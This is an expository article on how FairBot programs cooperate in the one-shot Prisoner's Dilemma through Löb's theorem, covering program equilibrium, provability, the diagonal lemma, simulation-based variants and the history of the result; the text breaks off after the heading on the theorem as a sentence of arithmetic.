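# Mutual cooperation of FairBots through Löb's theorem

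## Programs that read each other's code and decide by proof

FairBot is a computer program that plays the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Before moving, FairBot reads its opponent's source code. It cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise it defects. When two FairBots meet, each one's move depends on a proof about the other's move, so it is far from obvious that either can find one. Both do, and therefore cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician M. H. Löb published in 1955. The result is part of open-source game theory, the name Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) use in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* for the study of games between players who can inspect each other's decision procedures.

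### The game and its payoffs

Each player chooses C (cooperate) or D (defect) without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the points for every combination, with the row player's points first.

| | Opponent plays C | Opponent plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays C | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player plays D | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

D earns more than C against either move: 3 points instead of 2 if the opponent plays C, and 1 instead of 0 if the opponent plays D. Game theorists say that D dominates C. If both players follow this reasoning, they get 1 point each, although they would have gotten 2 each if both had played C. The game has a single round, so neither player can reward or punish the other afterwards.

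Some theorists have nonetheless argued for C. Anatol Rapoport held in the 1960s that two players who know each other to be rational should cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) quotes J. V. Howard's 1988 version of the argument, in which two players who are alike and face the same problem will choose alike, just as two good students get the same answer to the same sum. The only possible outcomes are then (C,C), worth 2 to each player, and (D,D), worth 1 to each, so C is the better choice. Douglas Hofstadter named this reasoning superrationality. It depends on the step from being alike to choosing alike, which decision theorists dispute. If the two choices do not depend on each other, D is still the better choice under the payoffs in the table.

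### Players that submit programs

In this version of the game, each player writes a computer program instead of choosing a move. A computer passes each program the source code of the other, runs both, and takes their outputs as the moves. The players receive the points. The notation X(Y) = C means that program X plays C when it receives the source code of program Y. Two simple programs ignore their input. CooperateBot always plays C, and DefectBot always plays D.

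The dominance argument is no longer conclusive in this new game, because it compares C with D while holding the opponent's move fixed. A writer who swaps one program for another also changes the text that the opposing program reads, and that program may then make a different move.

In the 1980s, Ken Binmore proposed a set-up of this kind, in which Turing machines (idealised computers) exchange their codes before play, though Barasz and colleagues note that he still rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) introduced the standard solution concept. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same. It is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which people choose programs.

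The pair (DefectBot, DefectBot) meets the definition. Every program earns either 1 or 0 against DefectBot, so no replacement does better than the 1 point that DefectBot already gets. The pair (CooperateBot, CooperateBot) does not meet it, since either writer could switch to DefectBot and get 3 points instead of 2. The goal is to find a pair that meets the definition and also plays (C,C).

Such a pair exists, and the program in it is short:

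```
ExactCopy(X):
    if X has the same text as this program, character for character:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

If both players submit ExactCopy, both comparisons succeed and each player earns 2. If one player submits anything else, the comparison in the other player's copy fails, that copy plays D, and the player who deviated earns at most 1. So neither player gains by deviating, and (ExactCopy, ExactCopy) is a program equilibrium with mutual cooperation.

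At least three people arrived at this program. According to LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, R. Preston McAfee stated it in 1984 in the language of recursion theory, the mathematics of what computers can compute, and Howard wrote it independently in BASIC in 1988. Tennenholtz's paper added the equilibrium concept and traced the trick to John von Neumann's idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Tennenholtz also proved a more general theorem, that programs allowed to randomise can support in equilibrium any pair of average payoffs the two players can reach with some choice of mixed moves, provided that neither gets less than the opponent could force on him. In this game, that minimum is 1 point.

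The exact-copy program fails to cooperate with a program that works the same way but is written differently. If someone adds a comment (a line for human readers that the computer skips) to one of two identical copies, their texts no longer match, so both play D and each writer earns 1. Changing the layout or translating one copy into another programming language has the same effect. Barasz and colleagues therefore call the program CliqueBot and compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

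A programmer could add a list of acceptable partners to the code, but someone would have to foresee every partner and check each one by hand. The program could instead run the opponent's code to see what it does, but in the simplest version of this approach, two programs that each begin by running the other never finish. The remaining option is to reason about the opponent's code without executing it, which requires a notion of proof that a machine can handle.

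### Proofs, Peano Arithmetic and the box

A formal proof is a finite list of formulas in a fixed symbolic language. Each line either is an axiom (a starting assumption of the theory) or follows from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. The last line is the theorem. A program can check a proof by comparing every line with the axioms and rules. Finding a proof is harder, but a crude search works. Critch and colleagues have their programs generate every string of characters up to a given length and check each one.

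Peano Arithmetic, or PA, is a standard theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its language has symbols for zero, addition, multiplication and equality, a symbol S for "the next number after", and logical expressions such as "not", "if … then" and "for every number". Its axioms include x + 0 = x and x + S(y) = S(x + y), along with others that allow proof by induction. The first two are enough to prove that 1 + 1 = 2, which is written in PA as S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0)). Substituting S(0) for x and 0 for y in the second axiom gives S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0), and S(0) + 0 equals S(0) by the first axiom.

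This language has no symbols for programs, but a program is a text, and one can turn any text into a number. If the sign 0 has the code 11 and the sign = has the code 12, the formula 0 = 0 becomes the number 111211. Source code and entire proofs turn into numbers in the same way. Logicians call these Gödel numbers, after Kurt Gödel. Every mechanical operation on texts then corresponds to an operation on numbers, and PA's language can describe all of these operations. "Program X outputs C on input Y" therefore becomes a sentence of arithmetic, though a very long one.

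The proof checker is itself a program, so its behavior can also be expressed in arithmetic. For any sentence φ, there is an arithmetical sentence that means "some number is the Gödel number of a PA proof of φ". This sentence is usually written □φ and read as "box φ" or "φ is provable".

The expressions □φ and PA ⊢ φ are easy to confuse because both mean that PA has a proof of φ. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains that PA ⊢ φ is a statement about PA made from outside it, whereas □φ is a formula in the language of PA and can occur as a line in a PA proof. This difference matters for FairBot because its action depends on what PA proves. The box makes it possible to state and prove inside PA that if PA proves that the opponent plays C, then FairBot plays C.

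A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, such as 0 = 1, and sound if it proves only true statements. Every sound theory is consistent, since a contradiction is never true, but a consistent theory can be unsound. An example is PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". Gödel showed that PA, if it is consistent, cannot prove its own consistency, so adding this axiom leads to no contradiction. But the axiom is false, so the enlarged theory is unsound. This matters for a program that acts on proofs, because a consistent but unsound theory could prove that the opponent plays C when the opponent actually plays D.

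### FairBot

With these notions in place the program takes only a few lines.

```
FairBot(X):
    if PA proves "X(FairBot) = C":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

CooperateBot's only instruction is to return C, so PA has a short proof that CooperateBot(FairBot) = C. FairBot finds this proof and plays C, and both sides earn 2. DefectBot always plays D, so the sentence "DefectBot(FairBot) = C" is false. If PA is sound, it cannot prove this sentence, so FairBot plays D and both sides earn 1. By the same reasoning, FairBot is unexploitable, meaning it never plays C against an opponent that plays D against it.

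FairBot's condition concerns what the opponent does, so the wording of the opponent's code matters only if it affects what PA can prove. Adding a comment or changing the layout makes no substantive difference, so two FairBots written by different people can still cooperate, where two programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves would both defect. However, FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, earning 2 when it could have earned 3 by defecting, which Barasz and colleagues count as a fault.

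### How a program can mention itself

To search for a proof of "X(FairBot) = C", FairBot needs its own source code, because X receives that code as input. FairBot cannot simply contain a full copy of its own text, because it would then have to be longer than itself. The program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself has the same problem.

Programmers solve it with a quine, a program that prints its own source code without reading it from a file. Here is one in the language Python:

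```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template with a gap marked by %r. The second line fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template itself and prints the result, which is exactly the two lines above. The program contains its text only once, as a template, and rebuilds the rest. A program can also use the rebuilt text for things other than printing. The exact-copy program compares it with the opponent's code, and FairBot inserts it into the sentence it tries to prove. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 guarantees that a construction like this works in every general-purpose programming language.

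Formulas have a counterpart, the diagonal lemma. Let B(x) be any formula of PA with one open place x for a number. The lemma states that there is a sentence G for which

PA ⊢ G ↔ B(⌜G⌝),

where ⌜G⌝ stands for the Gödel number of G and ↔ for "if and only if". In other words, for every property that arithmetic can express, some sentence is provably equivalent to the claim that it has this property itself.

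The construction follows the quine closely. For a formula with one free variable and Gödel number n, let diag(n) be the Gödel number of the sentence obtained by substituting n for that variable. Let d be the Gödel number of the formula B(diag(x)), and let G be the sentence B(diag(d)), obtained by substituting d for x. By the definition of diag, diag(d) is the Gödel number of G. So G is true exactly when B holds of G's own Gödel number, and PA can prove this equivalence by computing diag(d).

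For example, let B(x) be "x is an even number". The lemma then yields a sentence that is true exactly when its own Gödel number is even, which can be checked by computing the number. The lemma becomes more powerful when B involves the box. If B(x) is "PA has no proof of the sentence with number x", the lemma yields the sentence Gödel used to prove his incompleteness theorem. FairBot requires a slightly more general form of the lemma, with a second free variable for the opponent. This form yields a formula that refers to its own Gödel number in the way that FairBot's pseudocode refers to FairBot.

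### Where the result comes from

Vladimir Slepnev, an engineer at Google in Zurich, worked out the first versions on the forum LessWrong. In his 2010 post *AI cooperation in practice*, written under the forum name Cousin_it, he set readers two puzzles. The first concerned a program that searches all proofs up to an enormous length for a proof that it returns 1, then returns 1 if it finds one and 0 otherwise. The second concerned two programs that have each other's source code and each search for a proof that both return the same value. Slepnev believed that the single program returns 1 and that the two programs cooperate, but he warned that he had studied the subject for only four days and that his proof might be wrong. His proof follows the proof of Löb's theorem, with added limits on the length of each proof.

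He returned to the problem in May 2012 and posted sections of a planned paper under the title *Loebian cooperation version 2*. They first describe the exact-copy program, then one that should cooperate with any similar enough implementation of the same method, regardless of "coding style or comments". This program, too, looks for a proof that both sides make the same move, whereas FairBot looks for a proof that the opponent plays C. In another 2012 post, *AI cooperation is already studied in academia as “program equilibrium”*, Slepnev reported that economists and computer scientists had already published the exact-copy idea. He had found no earlier publication of cooperation through Löb's theorem. The planned paper remained a draft, but Barasz and colleagues credit it with the first proof that FairBot cooperates with itself.

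The published paper grew out of a draft that Patrick LaVictoire, then a postdoctoral mathematician in Madison, began in September 2012. The draft was about a more complicated program called Masquerade, and Slepnev had already found a fatal flaw in an earlier form of it. In April 2013, participants at a workshop held by the Berkeley-based Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) simplified Masquerade and arrived at a class of programs whose moves depend only on what can be proved about the opponent. Mihály Bárász and Marcello Herreshoff wrote software that computes how any two programs in the class play against each other. LaVictoire posted the paper on LessWrong in June 2013. In December Benja Fallenstein found and repaired a gap in one of the arguments, and the revised paper came out in January 2014. MIRI's *Robust Cooperation* (2014), a history of the paper, is based on conversations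 with many of the contributors.

### Programs that halt and formulas that need not

Slepnev's programs search only for proofs up to a fixed length. A program with no limit would find a proof whenever one exists, but would otherwise search forever. Against DefectBot, a FairBot with no limit would never reach the line that returns D. FairBot therefore needs a limit to run on a real computer, and whether two FairBots cooperate then depends on how long the relevant proofs are. Barasz and colleagues describe arguments about proof length as difficult and untidy.

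They therefore mostly use a second model, in which a player is an arithmetical formula with one free variable. To have X play against Y, one substitutes Y's Gödel number for the free variable in X. X plays C if the resulting sentence is true of the natural numbers and D if it is false. No computation has to finish, because an arithmetical sentence is true or false whether or not anyone can find out which. LaVictoire and colleagues also picture the same players as programs that no computer could run, because they consult an oracle, an imaginary device that always answers correctly whether PA proves a given sentence.

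Researchers disagree somewhat about how much the idealisation matters. Barasz and colleagues call the change of model a bait-and-switch, but they defend it because logicians know versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, so all their theorems should carry over with suitable limits. Critch and colleagues find the approach highly promising but consider it unclear whether existing results in logic suffice for every program in the class.

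The sections before the one on limited proof search use the formulas. In that model FairBot's definition shrinks to a single line, which PA proves for every opponent X:

[FairBot(X) = C] ↔ □[X(FairBot) = C].

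## The circular dependence between two FairBots

CooperateBot and DefectBot make their moves without looking at the opponent, so FairBot's move against them is easy to work out. Against another FairBot it is much harder. Call the two programs F₁ and F₂, and write A for the sentence "F₁ plays C against F₂" and B for "F₂ plays C against F₁". FairBot's definition gives two conditions:

A ↔ □B

B ↔ □A

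F₁ plays C exactly when PA proves B, and F₂ plays C exactly when PA proves A. If the two programs have the same text, A and B are the same sentence and only one condition remains, A ↔ □A. Neither program has an instruction to cooperate without a proof, or to take a "leap of faith", as Critch (2016) puts it in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. It therefore seems that neither program will cooperate first.

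### Two tempting answers

Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate, but most people try to follow the dependence step by step, which makes cooperation seem impossible. F₁ plays C only if there is a proof that F₂ plays C. But F₂ plays C only if it finds a proof that F₁ plays C, so the proof about F₂ has to show that F₂ finds a proof about F₁. That proof in turn has to show that F₁ finds a proof about F₂, and so on. The whole proof would seem to need infinitely many layers, but a proof is finite, so both searches would fail and both programs would play D. Critch and colleagues compare this reasoning to a stack overflow, the crash that occurs when a program calls itself repeatedly until it runs out of memory.

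The argument shows that one way of writing the proof never ends, but not that every proof must take that form. A line in a PA proof can state that some sentence has a proof without containing that proof. A short proof can establish a fact about the result of a very long computation. For example, if a program starts at 0 and adds 2 a trillion times, we can prove by induction in a few lines that the result is even, without doing the additions.

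The outcome can also seem open, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both appear consistent and neither seems favored. If both programs play C, each has found a correct proof that the other plays C. If both play D, neither has found such a proof, as expected, since a sound theory does not prove false sentences.

Critch and colleagues object that a program with a limited search and no random element always halts with the same output. Players that are formulas also have a definite outcome, because A is a sentence of arithmetic and is either true or false. So at most one of the two stories describes what happens. People who decide that the question has no answer are in effect predicting D, because FairBot plays D when its search finds nothing.

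Critch and colleagues mention another approach, starting with small search limits and working upwards, but it does not work here. Let FairBot_k be a FairBot that searches only proofs of at most k symbols. The approach would derive FairBot_k's move from that of a FairBot with a smaller limit, much as game theorists solve a game with many rounds by starting from its last round. But this game has only one round, and FairBot_k looks for a proof about another FairBot_k, so what happens between programs with smaller limits has no bearing on its move.

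Critch writes that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen face this question without a hint all answered it incorrectly at first, as did he. He gives no exact number and describes no procedure, so this is anecdotal. Critch and colleagues later reported asking around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty across several talks, and around 95% predicted D. The audiences had first discussed the question in small groups for about five minutes, so their answers were not independent. Still, training in computer science clearly does not make the right answer obvious.

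### Why the payoffs do not help

Two FairBots with the same text also receive the same input, so they make the same move, and the outcome must be (C,C) or (D,D). Hofstadter's superrational players would then choose (C,C), because it gives each side 2 points and (D,D) gives only 1. This argument does not show that FairBots cooperate, because their code does not use payoffs. They would play the same way if mutual defection gave 100 points.

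Caspar Oesterheld, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University who works on program equilibria, says in an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that the labels C and D could just as well be A and B. A program that outputs A if it can prove that its opponent outputs A, and B otherwise, will output A against its own copy, whatever A means.

If A means "defect", the program is FairBot's mirror image, CupodBot (short for "cooperate unless proof of defection"). It plays D if it finds a proof that its opponent plays D against it, and C otherwise. Critch and colleagues prove that two CupodBots with a large enough search limit both play D, even though C is their default and each would earn more from (C,C). So higher payoffs cannot be the reason two FairBots cooperate. Payoffs matter to the people who decide which program to submit, but they do not affect what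 the program does afterwards.

### Running the opponent's code

A programmer might try to avoid proofs altogether by running the opponent and copying its move:

```
MimicBot(X):
    run X(MimicBot)
    return the same move
```

This works well against simple opponents. MimicBot plays C against CooperateBot and D against DefectBot. This approach would also work if one player had to submit MimicBot first and the other could read it before writing a program. The second player would get 2 points for a program that plays C against MimicBot and only 1 for a program that plays D.

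Two MimicBots, however, never finish. MimicBot(MimicBot) begins by running MimicBot(MimicBot), which begins the same way, so no run reaches the line that returns a move. Oesterheld remarks that one would expect FairBot to have the same problem, with proofs in place of runs. The regress argument is correct for MimicBot, but people wrongly apply it to FairBot. A proof about a computation doesn't have to go through every step of it, as a run does.

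### A repair by chance

There is a simple way to stop the loop without using logic. Oesterheld published it in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) under the name ε-grounded FairBot, where ε (epsilon) is a small probability that the programmer chooses:

```
GroundedFairBot(X):
    with probability ε:
        return C
    otherwise:
        run X(GroundedFairBot)
        return the same move
```

The first instruction, which FairBot lacks, makes GroundedFairBot return C with probability ε without running its opponent. When two copies meet, each one usually runs the other, which usually runs the first again, and so on. Each run has a chance ε of ending the chain by returning C, so the probability that the chain is still going after n runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ. This approaches 0 as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. The last run returns C and every earlier run copies that move, so both programs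 cooperate with probability 1, however small the positive ε is. Only one of the two programs needs a positive ε, so GroundedFairBot also cooperates with MimicBot, which is the same program with ε = 0.

The chain always has a first run, and with probability 1 − ε that run starts another chain of the same kind. The average length T therefore satisfies T = 1 + (1 − ε)T, which gives T = 1/ε. If ε is 1/100, each side needs 100 runs on average, counting its own.

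GroundedFairBot resembles tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. In GroundedFairBot, the rounds take place inside the simulation, and the C that ends the chain corresponds to the first round.

Whether two copies form a program equilibrium depends on ε. If one player switches to DefectBot, the remaining copy cooperates with probability ε, which earns DefectBot 3 points, and otherwise defects, which earns it 1. DefectBot's average is 3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε. Mutual cooperation earns each player 2, so switching to DefectBot brings no gain if 1 + 2ε ≤ 2, or ε ≤ 1/2.

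A more cautious deviation does no better. Suppose a rival program plays D against GroundedFairBot with probability q. It receives the same source code in the simulation as in the actual game, so it plays D with probability q there too, and GroundedFairBot plays C with probability 1 − (1 − ε)q. In the payoff table, an opponent's C is always worth 2 points more than an opponent's D, and playing D oneself always adds 1 point. The rival's average is therefore

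2[1 − (1 − ε)q] + q = 2 − q(1 − 2ε),

which is never above 2 if ε is at most 1/2. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, gives the limit as 2/3, because he uses payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 4 for a lone defector.

The repair makes GroundedFairBot exploitable. Against DefectBot, it plays C with probability ε and gets 0, whereas FairBot never plays C against a defector if PA is sound. A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes the chains longer.

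| ε | Average number of runs on each side, two copies | DefectBot's average points | GroundedFairBot's average points against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1/10 | 10 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 1/100 | 100 | 1.02 | 0.99 |

Filan finds this somewhat wasteful, since the two programs go back and forth for a long time only to arrive at C, while the length of a proof that two FairBots cooperate does not depend on any ε. Oesterheld largely agrees and suggests that a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, could recognise the pattern and skip the nested runs.

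### Whether the two methods work together

Two people who want their programs to cooperate might choose different methods, such as FairBot's proof search and GroundedFairBot's simulation. Oesterheld showed in 2022 that these two programs still cooperate with each other. PA can prove two facts about them. First, if PA proves that GroundedFairBot plays C, then FairBot plays C, by FairBot's definition. Second, if FairBot plays C, so does GroundedFairBot, because it either plays C at once or copies FairBot's move. PA can therefore prove that "if PA proves that GroundedFairBot plays C, then GroundedFairBot plays C". By Löb's theorem, PA then also proves that GroundedFairBot plays C. FairBot finds that proof and cooperates, so GroundedFairBot cooperates too.

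Randomness is not part of PA, so Oesterheld treats the random choices as an extra input, an endless string of zeros and ones. If ε is 1/2ⁿ, GroundedFairBot plays C at once when the string begins with n zeros and otherwise runs its opponent. A proof about the program then only has to cover these two cases.

The result also covers a program that Critch and colleagues call CIMCIC, which cooperates if it finds a proof of the conditional "if this program plays C, then the opponent plays C". This is less demanding than FairBot's condition, which requires a proof that the opponent plays C, and it avoids most of the difficulty of analysing FairBot. When CIMCIC meets an exact copy of itself, both halves of the conditional are the same sentence, and "if A, then A" is provable in one line.

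PrudentBot is a variant of FairBot that defects against CooperateBot. In its original form, it also requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot. GroundedFairBot fails this requirement because it sometimes cooperates with DefectBot by chance. Oesterheld therefore modifies PrudentBot to accept a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. PrudentBot and GroundedFairBot then cooperate as long as θ is at most 1 − ε.

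Simulation has a clear practical advantage over proof when the opponent is something like a large neural network. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about such an opponent's output, but one can still run it. They also found that the original method can fail with three players. A program that simulates both opponents with probability 1 − ε starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average, and so does each of those. If ε is below 1/2, this number exceeds 1 and the simulations may multiply forever.

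Cooper and colleagues solve the problem by having each program first draw a random number that limits how many levels of simulation it can start. Each program then controls the random numbers it gives to the programs it simulates, so that they draw lower limits. If all players have access to the same random source, such programs can support almost every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows. Without a shared source they cannot, and Cooper and colleagues give a three-player game in which programs that rely on simulation cannot sustain full cooperation. The simple version is still enough for the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma.

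### Truth and provability

GroundedFairBot avoids the circular dependence because it sometimes cooperates unconditionally. FairBot never does, so the explanation for its cooperation must lie in the difference between a sentence being true and being provable.

The code of two MimicBots specifies only that each makes the other's move. In symbols this is A ↔ B, which holds if both sentences are true or both are false. The code doesn't determine which, and the programs never reach an answer when they run.

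For two FairBots the condition is A ↔ □B. Whether a proof of B exists depends on the axioms and rules of PA, so we cannot settle it by assumption. If both FairBots defect, then A and B are false, and none of the infinitely many possible texts is a proof of either. The claim that no such proof exists is mathematical, and it is false because the conditions on two FairBots have only one solution, mutual cooperation, although this needs a separate proof.

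### Henkin's question

Logicians came across the same puzzle long before anyone applied it to games. In 1952 Leon Henkin published a short question in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. It concerned a formula with some Gödel number q which expresses that the formula with Gödel number q is provable. In other words, the formula says that it is itself provable. If H is such a sentence, then

H ↔ □H,

which is exactly the condition on A when two identical FairBots meet.

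Gödel's sentence states that it is *not* provable. If a sound theory proved it, the sentence would be false, which soundness rules out. So it has no proof in the theory, and it is therefore true. The same reasoning does not settle Henkin's sentence H, which states that it is provable. Soundness alone allows H to be either provable and true or unprovable and false.

Halbach and Visser point out in *The Henkin Sentence* that Henkin asked whether his sentence H is provable or independent (neither provable nor refutable in the theory). Later authors often say he asked whether H is true. The two questions have the same answer, since H is true exactly when it is provable. Halbach and Visser think Henkin probably saw why he could leave out the possibility that the theory refutes H. If the theory refuted H, it would prove that H has no proof. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so the theory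 would thereby prove its own consistency, which Gödel had shown a consistent theory of this kind cannot do.

The logician Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on which formula expresses provability. He constructed one formula that makes the sentence provable and another that makes it refutable. Henkin supplied simpler examples. One amounts to "x is provable, and x is not this particular sentence", where the excluded sentence applies the formula to itself. That sentence is refutable, so a consistent theory does not prove it, and excluding it does not change which sentences the formula is true of.

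The same trick works with programs. Suppose we add a first line to FairBot that returns D if the opponent is an exact copy of the altered program. PA proves that the altered program plays D against its copy so, if PA is consistent, PA does not prove that it plays C against its copy. The altered program therefore still fits the description of FairBot: against every opponent, it plays C exactly when PA proves that the opponent plays C against it. Yet two copies of it defect against each other.

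PA can prove that the real FairBot fits the description, because this follows directly from the code. It cannot prove this for the altered program, because PA would then have to prove that it has no proof of a certain sentence, and therefore that it is consistent. So for two FairBots to cooperate, A ↔ □A must be provable, not just true.

In a 1954 review, Henkin objected to Kreisel's answer because "x is provable or is equal to q" is a different proposition from "x is provable", even if the two are true of the same sentences. His question was about the ordinary formula, "some number encodes a proof of x", and Kreisel's methods did not settle that case. Löb proved in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (1955) that the sentence is provable in that case.

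## Löb's theorem, step by step

Henkin asked about one particular sentence, but Löb answered him with a theorem about every sentence of arithmetic. If PA proves "if φ is provable in PA, then φ", then PA proves φ. In symbols, with → for "if … then":

if PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

The premise requires a proof in PA of the conditional □φ → φ. It's not enough for the conditional to be true, or for us to have good reasons to believe it, because the premise is, as Levine puts it, about what PA can prove about itself.

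The converse is trivial. If PA proves φ, it also proves "if X, then φ" for any sentence X, including □φ. So PA proves □φ → φ exactly when it proves φ.

### Why the theorem is surprising

If PA is sound, □φ → φ is true for every φ. If PA proves φ, then φ is true, and if PA does not prove φ, the conditional holds because □φ is false. The philosopher Graham Priest, writing in Inference (2021), calls Löb's theorem surprising because all of these conditionals are true, but PA can prove only those whose φ it can also prove.

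Critch illustrates this with the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a certain function. Mathematicians can express it in the language of arithmetic as a sentence, RH. Suppose that RH is false and nobody knows it yet. Someone might still make the cautious claim that if PA proves RH, then RH is true. If PA could prove this claim, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove RH, which is false, so PA would be unsound. Proving the cautious claim in PA is therefore no easier than proving the Riemann Hypothesis itself in PA.

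The same holds for the negation of RH. If PA proved both "if RH is provable, then RH" and "if not-RH is provable, then not-RH", it would prove both RH and not-RH. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove both conditionals, whether or not the Riemann Hypothesis is true.

The table shows four cases, assuming PA is sound. The third is a combinatorial statement that Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington showed in 1977 to be true but unprovable in PA.

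| φ | Does PA prove φ? | Is □φ → φ true? | Does PA prove □φ → φ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0 = 1 | No | Yes | No |
| The strengthened finite Ramsey theorem | No | Yes | No |
| The Riemann Hypothesis | Unknown | Yes | Only if it proves φ |

The usual argument for soundness is that PA's axioms are true and its rules lead from truths to truths, so every line of every proof is true. PA cannot carry out this argument for all sentences at once, because it would need a formula meaning "x is a true sentence of arithmetic", and Alfred Tarski showed that no formula of arithmetic has this meaning. Set theory can define arithmetical truth, and it proves □φ → φ for every arithmetical φ when □ refers to proofs in PA. When □ refers to proofs in set theory itself, Löb's theorem applies again, so set theory proves □φ → φ only if it proves φ.

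However, for any particular number, say 111211, PA proves "if 111211 encodes a proof of φ, then φ". If the number does encode such a proof, then PA proves φ, and the conditional follows. If it doesn't, PA can check that it doesn't, and the conditional holds because its first half is false. But PA generally has no single proof that covers all numbers together, and □φ → φ requires one, because □φ means that *some* number encodes a proof.

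### Three conditions on the box

The proof of the theorem uses the diagonal lemma and three facts about □. They hold for all sentences φ and χ.

| Name | Condition | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Necessitation | If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ | A proof is a finite text, so PA can verify by calculation that its Gödel number encodes a proof of φ. |
| Distribution | PA ⊢ □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ) | Writing a proof of φ → χ and a proof of φ one after the other, and adding χ as a last line, gives a proof of χ. |
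| Inner necessitation | PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ | PA can prove that the calculation which verifies a proof succeeds for every correct proof. |

Distribution relies on the rule called modus ponens, which allows us to write down χ once we have φ → χ and φ.

Necessitation applies only once PA has proved φ. It is easy to confuse with the conditional φ → □φ, "if φ is true, then φ is provable", which PA doesn't prove for every φ. If PA is sound, Gödel's sentence is true but has no proof in PA, so the conditional is false for that sentence. Inner necessitation does have the form φ → □φ, but it covers only sentences that begin with a box.

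Löb explains why those sentences are special. Let f be a proof checker that takes a number x and returns 0 exactly when x encodes a proof of φ. Then □φ means that f(x) = 0 for some x. A successful run of the checker is a finite calculation, and PA can prove that whenever f(x) = 0, that equation is provable. A proof of the equation gives a proof that f returns 0 for some number, which is a proof of □φ. So if φ is provable, □φ is provable too.

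Löb's paper lists five conditions, but Halbach and Visser note that the argument needs only these three. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, the three conditions simplify a set that David Hilbert and Paul Bernays introduced in 1939 to prove Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The conditions also rule out Henkin's refutable example, the formula "x is provable, and x is not E", where E is the sentence that applies this formula to E itself. A sentence is *accepted* if it satisfies the formula. PA proves that 0 = 0 is accepted and that E is not. If Distribution held for acceptance, PA would prove that "if 0 = 0, then E" is not accepted and therefore has no proof. PA would then prove its own consistency, which it can't do if it is consistent. Acceptance therefore violates Distribution, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply to it.

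Halbach and Visser point out that formulas that don't express provability can also satisfy these conditions, such as x = x, which is true of every number. Löb's theorem still holds in this case, because if every sentence counts as "provable", the premise □φ → φ is equivalent to φ.

### The proof

Assume PA proves □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence ψ that is provably equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". PA proves every line of the following table.

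| Line | Sentence | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) | Diagonal lemma |
| 2 | ψ → (□ψ → φ) | One direction of line 1 |
| 3 | □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) | Necessitation, from line 2 |
| 4 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | Distribution, from line 3 |
| 5 | □(□ψ → φ) → (□□ψ → □φ) | Distribution |
| 6 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □ψ → □□ψ | Inner necessitation |
| 8 | □ψ → □φ | Lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | □φ → φ | **The hypothesis enters here** |
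| 10 | □ψ → φ | Lines 8 and 9 |
| 11 | ψ | **Self-reference does its work here:** line 10 is the right-hand side of line 1 |
| 12 | □ψ | Necessitation, from line 11 |
| 13 | φ | Modus ponens, from lines 10 and 12 |

Lines 1 to 8 don't use the hypothesis, so they hold for every φ, including false ones. In words, suppose ψ has a proof. Since ψ is provably equivalent to □ψ → φ, that conditional has a proof too. PA can also verify the proof of ψ, so □ψ is provable. Together, the proofs of □ψ → φ and □ψ give a proof of φ.

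We now know that φ is *provable* if ψ is provable. By the hypothesis that φ holds if it is provable, we get line 10, "if ψ is provable, then φ". We chose ψ to be equivalent to this conditional, so a proof of line 10 yields a proof of ψ. For an ordinary sentence ψ, we would have no such proof and the argument would stop at line 10. Since ψ is provable here, φ follows from line 10.

Löb arranged the argument a little differently, and his order shows where the proof comes from. He first argues from outside PA that if PA proves ψ, it also proves □ψ by Necessitation, and therefore φ. He then carries out the same reasoning inside PA, which gives line 8. Together with the hypothesis, line 8 yields a proof of ψ. The condition of the first argument now holds, so PA proves φ.

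The proof doesn't assume that PA is sound or even consistent. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence, so the theorem would hold trivially. The proof is also constructive, so it shows how to turn any PA proof of □φ → φ into a PA proof of φ. The new proof is longer, and how much longer matters for FairBots with a limited search.

### The theorem as a sentence of arithmetic

So far, Löb's theorem is a statement about PA. There is also a version that PA itself proves, for every φ:

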